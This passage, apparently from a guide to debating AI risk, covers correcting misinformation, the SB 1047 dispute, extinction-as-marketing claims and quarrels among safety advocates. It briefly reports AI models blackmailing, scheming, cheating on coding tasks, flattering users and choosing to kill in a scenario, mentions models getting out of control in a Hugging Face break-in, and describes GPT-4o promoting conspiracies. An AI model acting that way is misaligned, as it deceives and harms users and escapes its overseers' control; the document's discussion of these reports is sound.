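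The evasive answer makes one claim the employee believes is false, that stopping everyone isn't possible. Most of the other sentences are defensible individually, but "some risks" conceals a 10% chance of extinction, and the answer omits the shares and the wish for a joint pause.

The honest answer will probably provoke a harder follow-up question, such as how the employee knows that the rivals are less careful. The employee could also lose their job for giving it. Nobody has tested whether this answer would persuade more people. It is honest only for someone with these beliefs. A colleague who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented should say that instead, and mention their own shares.

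## Correcting false claims and criticising allies

Even speakers who answer honestly will meet listeners who have heard false claims, some from the speakers' own side. People call many of these claims misinformation, but they use the word for three different things. A false statement of fact contradicts something anyone can check, such as the wording of a bill. A misleading inference starts from true facts and reaches a conclusion they don't support. In an honest disagreement, people accept the same facts and weigh them differently.

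| Kind | Example from critics of the safety movement | Example from safety advocates | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | A California bill could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. | No expert puts the risk of extinction below 10%. | Quote the document or survey. |
| Misleading inference | AI companies profit from extinction warnings, so the warnings are marketing. | AI models have blackmailed and cheated, so their goals must be alien. | Accept the facts and offer another explanation. |
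| Honest disagreement | Governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the training of models alone. | The chance of extinction is above 90%. | Name the premise in dispute and what would change your mind. |

The claim about alien goals comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of misbehaviour by AI models: blackmail and scheming, choosing to kill a person in an invented scenario, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic rants, extreme flattery, and driving users to delusion or suicide. They think such behaviour is to be expected if training gives models strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful.

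Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three co-founders of Mechanize, accept in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the incidents happened but reject the conclusion. They argue that the behaviour on the list is rare and distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's bad behaviour as evidence but dismiss its good behaviour as a product of training. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits might be planning to poison the office.

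They are right that the six incidents can't show whether a model's drives are alien or human, because both theories predict such misbehaviour. The incidents do count against the belief that it is easy to make AI reliably nice, a belief Yudkowsky and Soares were also attacking. The biscuit comparison is weaker. Nobody trained the colleague by rewarding every friendly remark, and we know a lot about what people who bring biscuits usually want. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be disastrous, so the argument for danger doesn't depend on alien drives.

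The rest of the dispute is an honest disagreement. Barnett and his colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle stage, in which it is about as hard to control as a large corporation and people can find and fix its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get only one try at the last step. The Hugging Face break-in fits both views, since OpenAI's models got out of control and people then noticed and responded.

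### What corrections change

Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate. *Fact-Checking: A Meta-Analysis of What Works and for Whom* (Nathan Walter and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and found that political fact-checks improved accuracy by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to make the average person who saw a fact-check more accurate than about 61% of those who didn't. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, 2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

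A correction rarely removes the whole effect of a false claim. In *Debunking* (2017), Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues combined the results of laboratory experiments in which people read false information and then a correction. The corrections had a large effect, but the false information still shifted people's answers by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations after they read the correction.

Many campaigners worry that a correction will backfire and strengthen the false belief. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a case in 2010, among conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Fear of backfire is therefore a poor reason to leave a false claim unanswered.

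Corrections have much less effect on which side people support than on their factual beliefs. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested a correction of Donald Trump's 2016 claims about rising crime in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020). His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. Someone who learns that a bill won't jail programmers may likewise still oppose it.

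In *Correction Format Has a Limited Role When Debunking Misinformation*, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2021) found that it made little difference whether a correction began with the fact or the myth, provided that people got the correct information. Timing matters more. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News* (2021), Nadia Brashier and colleagues labelled headlines as true or false before, while or after people read them. A week later, labels shown afterwards had cut mistakes by 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown alongside the headline and 6% for labels shown first. A speaker with 30 seconds can reasonably wait for a myth to come up before correcting it.

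Conversations with AI have produced some of the largest effects on false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The model could answer each person's own evidence, which a standard fact-check can't do.

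Costello and other colleagues then tested the reverse in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to promote them about as well as it lowered belief when told to debunk them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. So a long, patient conversation can change minds in either direction, and changing someone's mind doesn't prove that the speaker is right.

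These experiments mostly concerned claims known to be true or false, so the research applies to claims about what a bill contains, what a survey found or what an opponent said. It doesn't apply to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it probably won't, because nobody can fact-check either one.

### The false claims about SB 1047

The debate over California's SB 1047 left an unusually complete record of false claims and attempts to correct them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By July he was comparing the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

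The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill required developers to protect a model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training began. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. From 2026, it required outside auditors to check compliance every year. Soares's summary of the bill as more or less a duty to file annual safety reports leaves out most of these requirements.

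Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares four common claims with the bill's text. The table adds the changes legislators made before the final vote.

| Claim | Text when critics made the claim | Final text | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse a model. | "Reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from certainty | "Reasonable care" | No |
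| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. | Perjury for knowingly false statements to the state | Civil liability for false statements | No |
| The "kill switch" would end open-source AI. | Shutdown of "a covered model", and of modified copies the developer controls | Shutdown only of models and copies the developer controls | Unclear at first, then no |
| The bill covers start-ups. | Models costing over $100 million, plus very large fine-tuning projects with no minimum cost | A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Mostly no |

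The claim about a guarantee appears in a coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) posted in June. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter containing the claim about jail. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also set up a website that gave voters a form letter to send to their representatives.

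Officials began correcting false claims about the bill early. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill created no licensing system and that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. On 1 July Wiener answered the two firms point by point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called the claim about jail "categorically false" and a scare tactic, and explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

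Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with some reasonable arguments, which reflected an honest disagreement about how to write a law. Company officers would have had to swear to vague judgements about the size of future risks. The firm predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less useful. But it also said that officers might face criminal charges for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with its concession that perjury requires knowledge of the facts.

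The firm's argument about start-ups was partly right. The bill's clause on fine-tuning had no minimum cost at the time. But the firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was wrong, because the bill's definition of a developer included only people who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to do so. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, that amount would cost about $30 million, which few small companies could spend on modifying somebody else's model.

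Wiener made mistakes too. He wrote that the state's Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the committee had reported two weeks earlier that some remedies would also be available for an imminent threat. He said the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the text contained no such condition, and the final definition of a developer doesn't mention one. Errors like these weaken a correction, because opponents can answer them and ignore the rest.

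The claims continued to spread after July. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener her objections in a letter of 7 August (Lofgren, 2024). He was much gentler with a fellow Democrat, and his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) praised her expertise before disagreeing "respectfully" with claims that he said were partly inaccurate. *Setting the Record Straight*, published by the bill's supporters at Safe Secure AI, was blunter and called some of the House Democrats' claims "outright false". One was that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill did not require this, and the government had published guidance in July.

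In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes how such claims gained authority. Lovely writes that Nancy Pelosi cited the House members and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li when she opposed the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives. A legislator who saw only OpenAI's letter would have found respected names and few arguments to check. Correcting the first source is much less useful once people rely on later sources that cite it.

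The evidence doesn't fully support Lovely's title, because a lie requires knowing that a statement is false. Brookings uses the word "misrepresentation" and considers Li's claim about open-source models ambiguous because of the bill's drafting. Calling someone a liar also gives them a second accusation to deny, which they may find easier than defending the original claim.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated reasons differed from the false claims. He objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Someone who believed that the bill covered every start-up could not have made that objection, so Newsom may have understood the bill correctly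 and rejected it anyway, much as Trump's supporters accepted the crime figures and went on supporting him.

The false claims may have had more effect on the wording. Brookings thinks they probably helped to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a less demanding standard but one courts know well. However, it considers the most important late change to be a limit on when the Attorney General could sue, which Anthropic had openly requested. Nobody measured legislators' beliefs before and after the corrections, so we can't know how many votes were affected.

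After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to study frontier AI. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and expanded it after the group reported. According to the California State Senate, the bill turned the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

No later dispute seems to be as fully documented. The closest case from 2026 is the reporting that employees of AI companies had called for a slowdown, when "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down. That error mostly helped people who want a slowdown, so they had less reason to correct it. *Reason* magazine's objection that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise existing AI is different because the bill's wording gives some grounds for it.

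### Are extinction warnings a marketing strategy?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has published one of the most detailed versions of the claim that AI companies warn of extinction for commercial reasons. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm. He argues that AI companies do the opposite, talking about future harms to draw attention away from present ones.

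Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause that none of the executives observed. American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and praising voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken the Act. He also accuses Musk of using the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to undermine a planned high-speed railway.

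Some of this is fair. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the pause letter appeared, so people were right to question his motives. But a nonprofit wrote the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Extinction warnings are also much older than the AI Act. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The release of ChatGPT is another obvious explanation for the change in policy papers after 2022.

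The AI Act became law in 2024 with many rules about present harms, so any attempt at distraction succeeded at most partly. Hoes and Gilardi also found little evidence in their experiments that talk of extinction distracts the public.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If executives wanted rules about distant catastrophes instead of rules about present harms, they should have welcomed a bill that dealt only with catastrophes. One could reply that companies want the publicity without any rules, but that doesn't fit Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal to let the government block his own company's training runs, unless he means it to burden his competitors more.

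The comparison with tobacco also lacks evidence of intent. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced their companies to release internal documents. Kayser-Bril cites no such documents, and he admits that a secret agreement is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked. Some of them were plausibly opportunistic in this way, but a profitable warning can still be sincere.

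AlgorithmWatch's position paper is more careful. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects making superintelligence the sole focus. They criticise treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the debate then turns to how to align it rather than whether people want it. They also object to treating experts' guesses as measured frequencies. They add that a company can look responsible by funding research on extinction while avoiding answering for the harm it does now.

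People who want to stop building superintelligence should agree with the first objection, since they also deny that superintelligence is inevitable. The paper is less convincing when it traces concern about extinction to calculations that give enormous weight to future generations. The concern doesn't depend on them, because a 10% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 800 million lives even without counting future generations. Someone who rejects expected-value calculations altogether can still object that a few companies are imposing a deadly risk on everyone without asking.

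Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answers people who have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention from human rights. He says nobody would ask campaigners to drop climate change to focus on child labour. He also argues that campaigners on both issues want the government to protect the public, and that their infighting helps the companies that oppose regulation. His argument is persuasive where a measure serves both groups. For example, outside audits and incident reports could cover discrimination as well as loss of control. But a limit on training runs would do little about a biased hiring system already in use, so the groups will sometimes have to bargain over priorities.

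A short reply to the marketing claim could start from that common ground:

> Some executives may well talk about extinction because it suits them. That's a reason not to rely on their word. I want outside inspectors, public reports when things go wrong, and a regulator who can say no. Those rules should cover the harm AI is doing now. I also think the bigger danger is real, and so do scientists with no financial stake in AI.

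The reply concedes what may be true about motives and asks for something AlgorithmWatch already supports. It also keeps the claim about extinction, since dropping it to gain agreement would be dishonest.

### Criticism from inside and outside

People take criticism of their group much better from a member than from an outsider, which the psychologist Matthew Hornsey calls the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *"It's OK If We Say It, But You Can't"* (2002), Hornsey, Tina Oppes and Alicia Svensson showed people the same criticism of their group but varied who had supposedly made it. People were more defensive when they thought the critic was an outsider.

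In a later experiment by Hornsey and Armin Imani (2004), foreigners who criticised Australians did no better with Australian readers if they had long experience of the country. This is evidence against the idea that insiders' criticism is better received because they know more. Readers' reactions depended on whether they thought the critic cared about the group and wanted to help. An AI researcher who criticises campaigners should therefore gain more from showing a shared aim than from listing credentials, and members of a group can lose their advantage if others doubt their loyalty.

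A quarrel in spring 2026 shows how easily that happens. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but was writing for himself, criticised Amodei and a group of people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name. In a post on X, he said they assumed, among other things, that alignment is under control and international coordination is impossible until somebody proves otherwise.

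Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He pointed out that Amodei had publicly given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He also accused MIRI and some supporters of PauseAI of trying to sabotage every strategy but their own, and said he felt like a chump for cooperating with them.

Bensinger replied that his first post was sloppy, and that he had deliberately worded the attitudes to expose their flaws, hoping to wake people up. His real complaint was about Anthropic's typical public message, weighted towards the statements it promotes most. He said Amodei had mentioned the 25% on stage because someone asked him, and Anthropic had put no such warning on its front page. He added that few outsiders would know that "really, really badly" could include everyone dying.

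This is a much better argument than the one in the original post. Researchers could test it by showing people a sample of Anthropic's most widely seen statements and asking how dangerous the company thinks AI is. If people greatly underestimated how dangerous its leaders think AI is, Bensinger would have a strong case. Alexander's quotation shows only that the company's head has sometimes been frank.

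Bensinger also asked why Amodei's public attacks on views like MIRI's should count as cooperation when MIRI's attacks on Amodei count as betrayal. Alexander had no good answer and later withdrew the claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining its allies. Bensinger apologised for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy and for putting sarcastic criticism into what looked like a summary.

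The quarrel fits Hornsey's account fairly well, though one quarrel can't confirm it. Both men want a global pause, but each thought the other represented a hostile faction, and their guesses about motives caused much of the anger. They also disagreed about Anthropic, and being more polite would not have resolved that.

### Posing dilemmas

Bensinger had already learned a relevant lesson in 2025 from a dispute with the philosopher William MacAskill, who had written a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on Bensinger's response, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill listed views that Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him, including opposing government monitoring of computing power and wanting to race to superintelligence. MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1% to 10% and favours trying many measures at once,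 including ways to slow a sudden acceleration in AI progress. He also admitted where Bensinger's guesses had "a grain of truth", which made his corrections easier to trust.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked Bensinger how the misreading had happened. MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger took this as politeness. Shlegeris thought people at MIRI often mistake a claim that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world for a promise that a plan will work. He recommended asking an AI model whether a summary is fair before publishing it, since the models he tried had judged Bensinger's summary inaccurate from the review alone.

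Bensinger still thought MacAskill had been cagey, but he concluded that he should have posed dilemmas instead of guessing. He could have said that one belief seems to lead to one bad consequence and the opposite belief to another, then asked MacAskill which he accepted. When someone's position is vague, this works better than an ideological Turing test, because nobody can accurately restate a position that its holder hasn't made clear.

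A few months later, he guessed again. He could instead have asked Anthropic's leaders something like this:

> Do you think the danger already justifies strong government action? If so, why don't your most prominent statements say that? If not, what would have to happen first? If neither describes your view, what have I missed?

The last question matters because a dilemma can leave out the true answer. Someone might believe that strong action is justified but that a badly designed law would make things worse. Without a way to say so, they would reasonably feel trapped. Dilemmas also work poorly on people who don't reply, so a critic may eventually have to publish an interpretation of their position and label it as an interpretation.

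Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, was more generous to another reviewer of the book. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* has a blunt title, but Harms adds in the subtitle that the reviewer "gets the most important part right", and he begins by praising the reviewer's good faith. Readers therefore learn early on that the two share a concern, even though they disagree.

### Do radicals help moderates?

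Alexander's fear that blunt campaigners damage their allies is partly about radical flanks, the more extreme factions of a movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

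Some evidence comes from real protests. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group, so something else in the news could have contributed to such a small rise.

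None of this is a reason to use extreme tactics. Other experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that such tactics reduce support for the people who use them, and violence would be wrong even if it helped a moderate group in a poll. MIRI writes books and proposes treaties and is radical only in its aims, so the experiments give little reason to expect it to make moderates look better by contrast.

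They don't show that it harms moderates either, but MacAskill describes a case where it may have. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, thought that a stupid idea and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* was largely responsible. This is one person's recollection of one conversation, but it suggests a limit to the radical-flank effect, because listeners can't find moderates reasonable by comparison if they don't know there are two groups.

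Moderates can make the difference clear by stating their own proposal first, as in "I'd like outside testing before release; some of my colleagues want a complete halt". Calling the colleagues extremists is less useful because it can start another quarrel and leaves the proposal unexplained.

### One correction for two listeners

Suppose a campaigner for a pause and an opponent of regulation both write that more than a thousand AI employees demanded a slowdown. The campaigner is pleased about it, while the opponent presents it as proof that the companies want to shut out competitors. The facts in the correction should be the same for both.

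| Listener | Correction |
|---|---|
| Ally | The letter didn't ask for a slowdown. It asked the US government to support work on the tools that would make one possible. Some of the people who signed do want a slowdown, and you can quote them by name. I want a pause too, and I'd hate a reporter to dismiss your whole article over this. Could you change that line? |
| Opponent | The letter didn't ask for a slowdown. It asked the US government to support work on the tools that would make one possible. Some of the people who signed do want a slowdown, and at least one says the current pace isn't dangerous yet. People on my side have got this wrong too. You may still think the tools would help big companies. If so, which part worries you? |

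The speaker mentions a shared aim to the ally because Hornsey's research suggests that people accept criticism more readily from someone who seems to care about the group. It is sensible to message the ally privately first, then correct the claim publicly if the article has already spread. The speaker can't honestly claim to share that aim with the opponent, so admitting a mistake on the speaker's own side is a better way to show good faith. In both versions, the speaker avoids guessing why the person got it wrong.

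The correction has worked if both the opponent and the ally stop repeating the false claim, even though the opponent will probably still oppose regulation and the ally will still want a pause.
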